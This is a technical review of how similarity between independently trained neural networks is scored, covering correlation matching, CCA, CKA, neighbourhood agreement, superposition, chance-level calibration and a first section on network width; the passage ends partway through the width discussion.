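# Training conditions that make independently trained neural networks more similar

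## Networks trained from different seeds and how their agreement is scored

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer has many units, which multiply the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, add them up and apply a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs are good. In practice, the weights start at random values. The random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run, including the starting weights and often the order of the training examples.

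Networks trained with the same design and data but different seeds usually perform about equally well, but they may not work alike internally. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) review earlier studies, most of them on image networks, and call the conclusions mixed. Some studies found very low similarity between seeds, while others found that a simple linear map could join part of one network to part of another with hardly any loss.

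Some of that spread depends on how wide the layers are, whether the task has a rule to learn, how much data the runs share, and how long they train. Much of it comes from how agreement is scored. On the same inputs, two networks can agree perfectly by one reasonable measure and only moderately by another, and a little algebra shows why these results don't contradict each other.

### Units come in no particular order

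A unit's activation is the number it outputs for one input. The activations of a layer's p units on n inputs form a table with n rows, one per input, and p columns, one per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than thirty measures, defines this table as the layer's representation. Below, X is the table for network A and Y is the table for network B, with the same inputs in the same order and each column shifted so that its average is zero.

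Why bother with activations at all, when one could line up the weights of the two networks and measure how far apart they are? Take the kind of layer that Gurnee and colleagues study, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer of a language model:

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

x is the input vector, W_in and W_out are weight matrices, b_in and b_out are bias vectors, and σ is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. Neuron 3's parameters are the third row of W_in, the third entry of b_in and the third column of W_out. Swapping them with neuron 7's only reorders the terms in the output's sum over neurons, so the function does not change.

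The p units in a layer can be arranged in p! orders without changing the function the network computes. The narrowest layer in the networks trained in *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) has 96 units, which gives about 10^150 orders, and random initialization favours none of them. Two networks could therefore contain the same units and compute the same function, yet have weight tables that look unrelated. Weights can also differ in scale, at least when the activation function is the common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves everything downstream unchanged.

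A useful score must not depend on the order of the units, and preferably should not depend on the scale of each unit. Researchers can use a unit's column of activations to look for a similar unit in the other network.

### Agreement between single units

The natural way to compare two fingerprints is the correlation. For unit i of network A and unit j of network B, with columns x_i and y_j,

r_ij = (x_i · y_j) / (‖x_i‖ ‖y_j‖)

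where the dot stands for multiplying the two columns entry by entry and adding up, and ‖x_i‖ is the length of the column, the square root of its summed squares. The value is 1 if the two units rise and fall together exactly, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls.

A unit's *best correlation* is max_j r_ij, the highest value it reaches with any unit of the other network. Li and colleagues call the resulting pairing a semi-matching. Several units of A may end up with the same partner in B, and some units of B may end up with none. *One-to-one matching* forbids this. It looks for the ordering π of B's units that gives the highest average:

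matching score = (1/p) max_π Σ_i r_i,π(i)

where π(i) is the partner that the ordering assigns to unit i. The semi-matching average can never be lower than this one, since it maximizes the same sum with fewer restrictions. If the two layers differ in width, a "soft" version lets each unit split its share among several partners.

Reordering the units, adding a constant to a unit, or multiplying a unit by a positive number doesn't change either score, but mixing units together does.

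There is an obvious worry about taking the best of thousands of correlations, namely that something will come out high anyway. Gurnee and colleagues deal with it by subtracting a baseline. They take the activations in a layer of the other network, multiply them by a matrix of random numbers, which amounts roughly to rotating the layer's axes at random, and find the best correlation again. The *excess correlation* of neuron i is

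e_i = average over networks m of [ max_j r_ij(m) − max_j r̃_ij(m) ]

where r_ij(m) is the correlation with neuron j of network m and r̃_ij(m) the correlation with the j-th random mixture. Suppose the neurons of the other network were just arbitrary axes of some shared space. Then the real neurons and the random mixtures would do equally well and e_i would sit near zero. A high value means that two training runs settled on the same *axis*, which is a stronger finding than that both contain the same information somewhere.

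Gurnee and colleagues count a neuron as universal if its excess is above 0.5, which is true of only a small minority of the neurons in their models. They acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary. They also search every layer of the other model for a match, whereas Li and colleagues search only the corresponding layer. Because the papers define a matching neuron differently, their counts are not directly comparable.

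### Agreement between subspaces

A layer in a network usually computes weighted sums of the previous layer's units. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) explains that, as a result, multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix leaves the output unchanged if the next layer's weights are multiplied by the inverse. If the units are the axes of a p-dimensional space, each weighted sum of units is a direction in that space, and a set of directions spans a subspace. One can then ask whether two networks have the same subspace, regardless of which axes describe it.

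Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) answers this in stages. First, find the weighted sum of A's units and the weighted sum of B's units that correlate most strongly with each other:

ρ_1 = max over w and s of corr(Xw, Ys)

where w and s are lists of weights, one per unit. Then find the next best pair, under the condition that each new sum is uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own network, and go on until the smaller layer has no directions left. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, show how to get all the pairs at once. Write Σ_AA for the covariances among A's units, Σ_BB for those among B's, and Σ_AB for those between the two networks. The canonical correlations are the singular values of the matrix

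Σ_AA^(−1/2) Σ_AB Σ_BB^(−1/2)

The two outer factors remove each network's own scales and internal correlations, leaving the relation between the networks. The simplest summary is the mean, (ρ_1 + … + ρ_c)/c, where c is the number of units in the smaller layer. This mean stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of either layer.

That generosity has a cost, because a direction that carries almost nothing counts as much as one that carries nearly everything. Morcos and colleagues followed single networks through training and saw many canonical correlations still drifting long after performance had levelled off, and they took those directions to be noise. Their remedy is projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA:

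PWCCA = Σ_i α_i ρ_i, with α_i = a_i / Σ_k a_k and a_i = Σ_j |h_i · x_j|

Here h_i is the i-th canonical direction in network A, that is Xw_i scaled to length 1, and a_i adds up how much of every unit in A lies along it. Directions that account for more of the activity get more weight. (Morcos and colleagues usually report the distance, 1 minus this number, so in their graphs low means similar.)

PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the two networks, so the score depends on which network goes first. Rotating the first network can also change the score. Klabunde and colleagues' table lists PWCCA as sensitive to the order of the units too, but this looks like a mistake because a_i is a sum over units, which does not depend on their order.

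Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought into this field, takes another route. In its linear form,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. YᵀX holds, up to a constant, the covariance of every unit in B with every unit in A. The numerator adds up the squares of all of these, and the denominator scales the result so that it runs from 0 to 1.

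Linear CKA can also be understood in terms of similarities between inputs. XXᵀ is a table with one row and one column per input, and each entry measures how similar network A's activity is for two inputs. YYᵀ is the corresponding table for network B. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables after centering, so it measures how similarly the two layers arrange the inputs, without comparing individual units.

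CKA weights each direction by its variance in both networks, and its score can differ widely from those of CCA-based measures. Suppose layer A has two independent units, one with standard deviation 10 and one with standard deviation 1. Layer B contains the first unit's signal and an independent third signal that A lacks, both with standard deviation 1. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so mean CCA is 0.5. PWCCA is 10/11, or 0.91, with A first and 0.5 with B first. Linear CKA is 0.71. All of these scores are correct, but they measure somewhat different aspects of how much the two layers share.

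Kornblith and colleagues give two arguments for preferring CKA. First, they prove that if a layer has at least as many independent directions as there are inputs, every score that, like CCA, is unaffected by any linear mixing of the layer's units gives the same value whatever the network has learned. This happens because weighted sums of the units can then reproduce any list of numbers, one per input. Second, they trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different initial weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested how often each layer of one copy scored as most similar to the corresponding layer of another. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, ordinary linear regression 45.4%, PWCCA 11.1%, and mean CCA 1.4%. Random guessing among nine or ten layers would do about as well as PWCCA.

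This result counts against the CCA family, but perhaps less than it seems to. The test requires a measure to tell neighbouring layers apart. A measure that does this badly could still be passable for comparing the same layer under two conditions, such as when testing whether wide networks agree more than narrow ones. On transformers, the type of network behind current language models, Kornblith and colleagues found that all the measures passed.

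Two networks can have high CKA in a layer even when they share only part of what it represents. In the 64-unit second-to-last layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, networks from two seeds shared a subspace of only about 10 dimensions, which matches the number of image classes. This subspace consisted mostly of the directions with the largest variance, which CKA weights most.

### Agreement about neighbours

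One can relax the comparison further and keep only the question of which inputs lie close together. For input i, let A_k(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours among the other inputs according to network A, and B_k(i) the same according to B. Neighbourhood agreement, in the form that Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, write down, is

(1/nk) Σ_i |A_k(i) ∩ B_k(i)|

where the bars count the inputs that both sets contain. If k is 10 and an average input keeps 6 of its 10 neighbours, the score is 0.6. Klabunde and colleagues give a variant that divides by the number of inputs found in either set, and the same overlap then scores 6/14, or 0.43, so it matters which version a paper uses.

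Rotating a layer preserves all distances, so it also preserves all neighbours. Shi and colleagues point out that neighbourhood agreement is also unaffected by some changes that affect CKA. For example, stretching all the distances by a nonlinear rule that keeps their order leaves every neighbour set unchanged but can lower CKA. Agreement about neighbours is therefore a weaker claim, because two networks can have the same neighbour sets but different distances between points.

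| Score | Reorder the units | Rescale one unit | Rotate the layer | Mix by any invertible matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best correlation, one-to-one matching | same | same | can change | can change |
| Excess correlation | same on average | can change | can change | can change |
| Mean CCA | same | same | same | same |
| PWCCA (changes to the first network) | same | can change | can change | can change |
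| Linear CKA | same | can change | same | can change |
| Neighbourhood agreement | same | can change | same | can change |

Any score that stays the same under rotation and under rescaling of single units also stays the same under any invertible linear mixing of the units. This is because, as Kornblith and colleagues note, any invertible matrix breaks down into a rotation, a rescaling of the axes and another rotation.

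These are all raw scores, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated representations can score above zero on them.

### Two networks with two units each

The gap between unit agreement and subspace agreement is easiest to see in a case small enough to work out by hand. Let network A have two units, f1 and f2, whose activations are independent and have variance 1. Let network B also have two units:

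g1 = (f1 + f2)/√2 and g2 = (f1 − f2)/√2

These have variance 1 as well (one half from each signal), and they are uncorrelated with each other.

The correlation between a unit of A and a unit of B is 1/√2, about 0.71, for every pair except f2 and g2, where it is −0.71. The best correlation of each unit in A is therefore 0.71, and the best one-to-one matching, which pairs f1 with g2 and f2 with g1, also averages 0.71. Since the square of 1/√2 is one half, no unit of B accounts for more than half the variance of any unit of A. The excess correlation is 0.30, because two random mixtures reach a best correlation of 4/π², about 0.41, on average. If B contained f1 and f2 themselves, the excess would be 0.59.

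The units of A and B span the same subspace, because (f1 + f2)/√2 equals g1 and (f1 − f2)/√2 equals g2. Both canonical correlations are therefore 1, and so are mean CCA and PWCCA. For CKA, with the number of inputs divided out, the four covariances between the networks are each 0.71 in size and their squares add up to 2. The denominator is √2 times √2, which is also 2, so CKA is 1. Network B is network A with its axes rotated and one of them flipped, so the distances between inputs are the same and neighbourhood agreement is also 1.

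B contains all the information in the other network. A later layer that needs f1 can compute it as (g1 + g2)/√2. But someone who searched B for a single unit corresponding to f1 would find only a mediocre match, and might well conclude that the two networks had learned different things.

Multiplying g2 by 10 makes the subspace measures give different scores as well. The unit correlations do not change, and CCA and PWCCA stay at 1, but linear CKA drops to 0.71 because one direction now dominates how B arranges the inputs.

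### What four image networks had in common

Real networks fall somewhere in between. Li and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each from a different random initialization. The design was close to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected ones. AlexNet split some layers into two halves, and they removed this split because it would have imposed a grouping on the units. A unit in a convolutional layer is a channel, one small filter that the network applies at every position in the image, and each position counts as a separate observation.

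The four networks were almost indistinguishable from the outside. They classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly.

Inside, many units of one network had a nearly perfect counterpart in another. In conv1 the best correlations started near 1 and then fell off to about 0.3. The share of units in the first network that had *no* partner in the second with a correlation above 0.5 varied a great deal with depth:

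| Layer | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units without a match above 0.5 | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

The matching results do not seem to be due to the choice of correlation. Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relations, and seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 were the same.

For well-matched units, semi-matching and one-to-one matching mostly gave the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the networks use different numbers of units to represent the same thing. If one network represents human faces with six filters and the other with five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth filter with an almost unrelated one. Clustering the units turned up real cases, such as four units in one network and three in the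 other that all responded to green objects.

A more direct test for shared subspaces used a linear map trained to predict each unit of one network from the units of another, with a penalty that pushes most of the map's weights to zero. In conv1 and conv2, good predictions needed only a few units, whereas they would need a little of every unit if the networks differed by an arbitrary rotation of the whole layer. A penalty of 0.001 raised the prediction error from 0.170 to 0.172 in conv1 and from 0.372 to 0.392 in conv2, compared with no penalty. At that setting, each conv2 prediction used an average of 2.5 units. In conv1, the average was 4.7 units with a somewhat stronger penalty, which made the predictions less accurate.

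Some units have individual counterparts in other networks, while others match only as small groups. In these groups, a handful of units in each network span about the same few dimensions along different axes, much as in the two-unit example. Li and colleagues describe this as a mix of local and slightly distributed codes.

The evidence for shared subspaces is thinner than the paper's summary suggests, because it comes almost entirely from the first two layers. Shared subspaces would have been most informative in conv3, conv4 and conv5, where unit matching was worst, but the linear map did poorly there even without a penalty. Its lowest errors in those layers ranged from 0.38 to 0.44, compared with 0.48 to 0.50 at the strongest penalty, where few weights can remain nonzero. Li and colleagues did not know why. The deeper layers may really have differed between networks, or the fitting may have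 gone wrong. A very small penalty lowered the error in all five layers, which is a sign that the unpenalized maps were not as good as they could have been. The 2015 results therefore show that single units in the deeper layers mostly fail to match, but not whether the subspaces match.

### More features than units

One possible reason single units fail to match between networks that learned the same task from the same pictures is that a unit often doesn't represent a single feature, meaning a property of the input that a network might need to represent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies small networks that have to store several features in a layer with fewer units than features. One such network has five features and two units. If the features are active most of the time, it stores the two most important ones and drops the other three. If they are rarely active, it can store all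 five as directions in a plane, because two of them are seldom active together and so seldom interfere. Storing more features than there are units in this way is called superposition. Because the five directions share two axes, single units have to respond to several features.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) defines a layer as being in superposition if its activity is y = Az, where z lists the n features, y lists the m units, m is smaller than n, and the matrix A specifies how much each feature contributes to each unit. Networks trained from different seeds can have the same z but different A.

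Unit matching can understate the similarity of two networks that represent the same features if their units mix features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, compare a network whose units each carry one feature with a network whose units each mix k features equally. The best possible correlation between their units is 1/√k, which is 0.58 for three features. If both networks mix features, the correlation depends on how each one groups them. Suppose one network pairs features (1,2), (3,4) and so on, while the other pairs (2,3), (4,5) and so on. Each unit then shares one of its two features with its best match, and their correlation is one half.

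Longon and colleagues also checked that training produces such differences. They trained pairs of toy networks with 8, 16 or 32 units to store 64 features, using a different seed for each network in a pair. The two networks arranged the features they had both stored so differently across units that almost no unit had a partner in the other network with a score above 0.5. The researchers then applied a sparse autoencoder to each network. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a longer list of mostly zero entries, ideally with one feature per entry. In the 16-unit and 32-unit pairs, matching these entries gave much higher scores than matching units. In the 8-unit pair it gave lower scores, probably because the two networks had stored different features.

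The results are less consistent for full-size image networks. When two ResNet50s, a common convolutional design, were trained from different seeds, the autoencoders raised their matching score at a deep layer but lowered it at an intermediate one. For vision transformers, they raised it at both layers. Longon and colleagues concede that nobody can inspect the true features of such networks, and that an autoencoder might create similarities rather than reveal existing ones.

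Superposition lowers subspace agreement as well as unit agreement, whereas the rotation in the two-unit example lowers only unit agreement. When n features pass through m units, the layer keeps only an m-dimensional projection of an n-dimensional space, and two networks can keep different projections. Liu and colleagues calculate that for two independent random matrices A, linear CKA is about m/n when m is much smaller than n. Their fuller formula, for normally distributed entries, is m/(m + n + 1). With the same 64 features in both networks, this formula gives 0.33 for 32 units and 0.11 for 8 units.

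They acknowledge that independent random matrices are a pessimistic assumption, since two runs of the same training program may well pack features in related ways. But raw scores also fell with compression when they trained the packing from two seeds. A low CKA between two seeds is therefore weaker evidence of different features than it appears. A rise in CKA from narrow to wide layers could also partly reflect looser packing, even if the networks share no more features.

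### Similar insides, similar outputs, similar training

None of these scores compares the networks' final outputs. Klabunde and colleagues call similarity of outputs functional similarity and distinguish it from representational similarity. If two networks give clearly different outputs, their activity must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step alone accounts for the difference. But networks can produce the same outputs from quite different activity. The four networks of Li and colleagues, for example, had accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other but hardly any matching units in conv4.

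*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of models, two models can assign arbitrarily close probabilities to every output and still have very dissimilar representations. The proof does not show that ordinary training often produces such pairs, but it does mean that comparing outputs cannot replace the measures above. For example, *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compares the predictions of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters across five seeds. Its results concern only those predictions, although its title could suggest a study of internal activity.

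Shi and colleagues describe a model's learning conditions by five items: the data distribution, the amount of data, the model class, the objective and the training procedure. In a seed-controlled comparison, both networks share all five and differ only in their random draws. If pairs of wide networks then agree more than pairs of narrow ones, and only the width differs between the two sets of pairs, width is the likely cause. Gurnee and colleagues varied only the seed because they assumed this was the smallest possible change to a model, so the agreement they found would be a rough upper bound on what to expect after larger changes.

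Changing only the seed can change a network's initial weights, the order of its training data, or both. *PolyPythias* (2025) extends a family of open language models to ten seeds at each of five sizes, and is one of the few collections large enough for this kind of work. In its standard runs, a new seed changes both the initial weights and the data order, according to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026). Separate variants change only one of the two.

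Comparing model families is different from comparing seeds. Gröger and colleagues and Shi and colleagues take part in a debate about whether larger and more capable vision and language models are more alike. These models come from many developers and differ in design, data and objectives, so agreement between them is impressive. But the larger models have usually also seen more data and trained for longer, so we cannot tell from a trend across families which of these conditions produced it.

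## Similarity scores that rise by chance in larger networks

On a fixed set of inputs, CKA rises with network width even when the two networks being compared have nothing in common. If a researcher trains pairs of networks from different seeds and finds a higher CKA for wide pairs than for narrow ones, that doesn't by itself show that the wide networks are more similar. Gröger and colleagues explain why the score rises by chance, propose a correction, and apply it to a well-known result about vision and language models.

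### Chance agreement between unrelated layers

Let layer A have d_x units and layer B d_y units, and let every unit vary independently of every other with variance 1. Statisticians call such data, which vary equally in every direction, isotropic. The true covariance between a unit of A and a unit of B is 0. On n inputs, though, the measured covariance comes out a little above or below 0, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). The numerator of CKA adds up these squares, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. Over all pairs of units they come to

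E‖XᵀY/(n − 1)‖² = d_x·d_y/(n − 1)

where E is the average over random draws of the data. Gröger and colleagues call this quantity the interaction energy. On 1,000 inputs it is about 10 for two unrelated layers of 100 units, and about 1,000 for two layers of 1,000 units.

The denominator of CKA grows too, but more slowly at first. If both layers have d units, comparing a layer with itself gives d variances near 1, which contribute d, and roughly d² accidental covariances, which contribute about d²/n. So

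CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d/(n + d)

While d is much smaller than n, this is close to d/n, the order of magnitude that Gröger and colleagues give.

Neighbourhood agreement also has a chance level, but it doesn't depend on width. If networks A and B are unrelated, B's k nearest neighbours of an input are effectively a random draw from the other n − 1 inputs. Each of A's k nearest neighbours is among them with probability k/(n − 1), so this is also the expected fraction of neighbours the networks share. The best correlation between a single unit and any unit in the other network does rise with width, but very slowly.

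For 1,000 inputs and independent, normally distributed units, the numbers are roughly these:

| Units per layer | Linear CKA, unrelated layers | Neighbourhood agreement (k = 10), unrelated layers | Best correlation, unrelated layers | Linear CKA when the true value is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.93 |

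The last column matters most for seed comparisons, since two networks with the same training are expected to be related. It shows the case where each unit of A has one counterpart in B with a correlation of 0.5. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be 0.25 at any width. Gröger and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider. When there are far more dimensions than inputs, all inputs end up about equally far apart in both networks, so the two tables of similarities look the same whatever the networks have learned.

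In simulations with unrelated data, the CCA-based score PWCCA rose towards its maximum once the number of dimensions reached the number of inputs, while mean CCA peaked around that point and then fell.

### Real activations vary along fewer directions

Real layers are not isotropic. A few directions usually carry most of the variance, and this lowers the chance level of CKA, often by a lot. There is an exact formula for the average CKA over all possible mispairings of the inputs:

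average CKA = √(PR_A · PR_B)/(n − 1), with PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

Here λ_i is the measured variance along the i-th principal direction of a layer. PR, the participation ratio, indicates how many directions carry substantial variance. It equals d if all d variances are the same and 1 if a single direction carries all the variance. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence* (2013) gives this formula for the RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA on centered data, and Shi and colleagues use it for neural networks.

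In a 1,000-unit layer whose directions all have equal true variance, the variances measured on 1,000 inputs still differ by chance. PR is therefore only about 500 and the baseline is 0.5, which agrees with the isotropic estimate above. If the true variance of the i-th direction instead falls off as 1/i, PR drops to about 33 and the baseline to 0.03.

Extra width therefore inflates CKA only if it adds directions with a fair amount of variance, which it seems to do in practice. Gröger and colleagues compared last-layer features within two families of vision transformers, always on the same 1,024 images, and their method's correction rose with the combined width of the two layers (a correlation of 0.88). According to the formula, training could also shift the baseline without a change in width, by spreading a layer's activity over more directions.

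### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often do not know which layer of one model to compare with which layer of another, so many score every possible pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

If chance scores have mean μ and a spread of about σ, the expected maximum over M layer pairs is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where C is a constant. This bound grows slowly, with √(log M) rising by only a quarter between 144 and 2,304 pairs. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than M. Still, when Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models with eight times as many dimensions as inputs, the highest CKA was systematically larger for models with 128 layers than for models with 2. Deeper models also tend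 to be wider, so the effects of depth and width usually occur together.

### Calibration by shuffling the inputs

The correction needs no formula for the chance level. It measures that level on the networks themselves:

1. Compute the score s with the correct pairing, where row i of X and row i of Y belong to the same input.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y. Network A's response to one photograph now stands next to network B's response to a different one. The widths and the variances within each network stay exactly as they were, and only the correspondence between inputs is gone.
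3. Compute the score again, and repeat the shuffling many times. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles.
4. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

Rescaling leaves a perfect score of 1 unchanged and sets a score to 0 if shuffled data often reach it. The p-value is the share of all scores, from both the shuffled and the real data, that are at least as high as the real score.

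If the reported score is a maximum over layers, the researcher has to take the same maximum for each shuffle, after applying that shuffle to all layers of B and recomputing the score for every layer pair.

In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, this procedure gives about 0.25 for all three widths in the table. On simulated unrelated data, the calibrated scores stayed at zero and the false positive rate stayed at or below 5%, including when the noise had heavy tails.

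### Vision and language models after calibration

The Platonic representation hypothesis is the idea that more capable models converge on one shared representation, even if some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison behind it with 12 language models from three families and 17 vision transformers from five, which makes 204 pairs. They used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, giving the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models. The pairs had between 0.19 and 8 dimensions per input, so many were well within the range where chance affects the score. Each pair's score was the maximum over layers.

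They then correlated these scores with how capable the language model was:

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation; one vision family only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbourhood agreement, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbourhood agreement, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

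After calibration, the global scores largely stop rising with scale, though 0.45 is not negligible. Neighbourhood agreement keeps almost all of its trend, as expected for a score whose chance level here is 0.01 for k = 10. All 204 pairs remain significantly more similar than chance on both global and local scores.

A version of CKA that responds only to very short distances gave scores no higher than chance for most pairs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models become similar in which inputs they place near each other, but not in the distances between those inputs.

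### Disputes over the correction

Shi and colleagues object to calibrating the maximum score across layer pairs, because the threshold tends to follow the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest score. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 at a layer with a baseline of 0.05, and another of its layers has a baseline of 0.30. Its calibrated maximum is 0.29. A larger model scores 0.55 at the corresponding layer, again with a baseline of 0.05, but another of its layers has a baseline of 0.45. Its calibrated maximum is only 0.18, even though its score at the best layer is higher.

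They found the same pattern in the threshold across four families of language models. Calibrating the maximum changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1, from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA. For Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When the layers were fixed in advance, either halfway through the model or at the end, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any of the four families.

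This is a serious objection to the claim that global convergence is an artifact, but it doesn't establish that the convergence is real. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The sign of the trend at a fixed layer also depends on preprocessing, which makes it weak evidence for or against convergence. For BLOOMZ at mid depth, leaving out a step that clips extreme activations changed the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbourhood agreement from 0.84 to −0.92.

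Another reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), accepts the calibration but disputes the contrast between local and global similarity. For each model, it connected all inputs by the network of links with the smallest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, then counted the links that two models share. This score also kept its trend with scale. Agreement weakened when the lengths of the shared links also had to match, about equally for trees and for neighbourhoods. On this view, the important difference is between relations (which inputs are linked) and distances. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree is a less global measure than it looks.

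Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that the surviving agreement is even very local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, which in such a small collection may not be close at all. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that both handle images, or both handle text, still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours. Overlap seems even more stable between models that differ only in seed. Shi and colleagues compared four such pairs of 410-million-parameter Pythia models, and their overlap stayed practically flat as the number of inputs grew from 256 to 16,384.

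Debiased CKA is an alternative to shuffling. Much of the chance level of CKA comes from the diagonals of the two input-by-input tables, which compare each input with itself and so have large positive entries in any network. Debiased CKA leaves these entries out and adjusts the remaining terms so that unrelated data score 0 on average. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show why this matters for brain recordings, which have many dimensions and few inputs. When they shuffled the brain responses, ordinary CKA with an image network fell only slightly for one kind of recording and not at all for another, while debiased CKA fell to zero.

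For a single pair of layers, Gröger and colleagues found that debiased and calibrated CKA nearly coincide. Debiased CKA does not correct for picking the best layer, but with 1,000 inputs its chance fluctuations are only about 0.0014, so even the highest score among thousands of unrelated pairs would stay below 0.01. The fall from 0.65 to −0.01 in the table is therefore puzzling. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trends of debiased CKA by at most 0.06. They measured trends by size within each model family, while Gröger and colleagues pooled the families and ranked the models by capability, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

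Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that debiased CKA still depends on the number of recorded units when the data are not random. This is mainly a problem in neuroscience, where an electrode reaches only a small sample of cells, whereas researchers can record every unit in an artificial network.

### Networks that differ only in seed

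The same arithmetic applies to seed pairs, although the numbers from the vision and language models don't. If a study keeps width and depth fixed while it changes, say, the length of training, the chance level stays about the same and has little effect on the comparison. It can still change if training alters how many directions a layer uses. In a study that varies the width itself, the chance level can change with the width and affect the comparison.

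How much chance raises the scores depends on the number of inputs. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compares layers of 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions on 25,000 inputs. Even isotropic layers of those sizes would score only 0.04 and 0.08 by chance, and debiased CKA was at most 0.00054 in a shuffled control. The risk is higher for convolutional layers than one would expect from their number of channels. If a researcher counts each channel at each image position as a separate dimension, 64 channels on a 16-by-16 grid make 16,384 dimensions, more than the 10,000 images in a typical test set.

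Calibration lowers high scores only slightly, but it can remove much of the difference between moderate scores. A CKA of 0.95 between networks trained from two seeds becomes 0.94 with a threshold of 0.09, and 0.90 with a threshold of 0.5. If CKA rises from 0.6 in narrow networks to 0.8 in wide ones while the threshold rises from 0.09 to 0.5, the calibrated scores are 0.56 and 0.60, so most of the apparent effect of width disappears.

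Scoring above the shuffled baseline is also easy for two networks that see the same inputs. Two independent random linear maps from 100 dimensions to 1,000 both roughly preserve the distances between inputs, so their true CKA is about 0.91 without any training. For seed pairs, the size of the calibrated score is therefore more informative than its significance.

Testing whether individual units agree requires a different control, because two networks that span the same subspace along unrelated axes would easily pass the shuffling test. Excess correlation uses such a control, randomly mixing the units while keeping the inputs matched between networks.

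## Network width

The width of a layer is the number of units in it, or the number of channels if the layer is convolutional. Depth is the number of layers. Two neighbouring fully connected layers of N units have N² weights between them, so doubling a network's width roughly quadruples its parameter count, while doubling its depth roughly doubles it. A "bigger" model usually means one with more parameters, which can come from either width or depth, so measuring the effect of width requires changing only the width.

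### Width sweeps from 2018 to 2025

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each from a different random initialization. Their standard design had eleven convolutional layers, with 64 channels in the first and 512 in the last. They multiplied every layer's width by the same factor, using thirteen factors from 0.25 to 7, and measured the PWCCA distance (1 minus the PWCCA score) between the networks in each group. The wide networks were much closer to each other than the narrow ones were.

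The researchers had expected wider networks to be more similar, based on the lottery ticket hypothesis. This is the idea that large networks train well because they are likely to contain a small subnetwork whose starting weights happen to be good. If so, two wide networks would be more likely to contain the same good subnetwork. The result is consistent with this explanation but also with others, and the experiment did not look for subnetworks.

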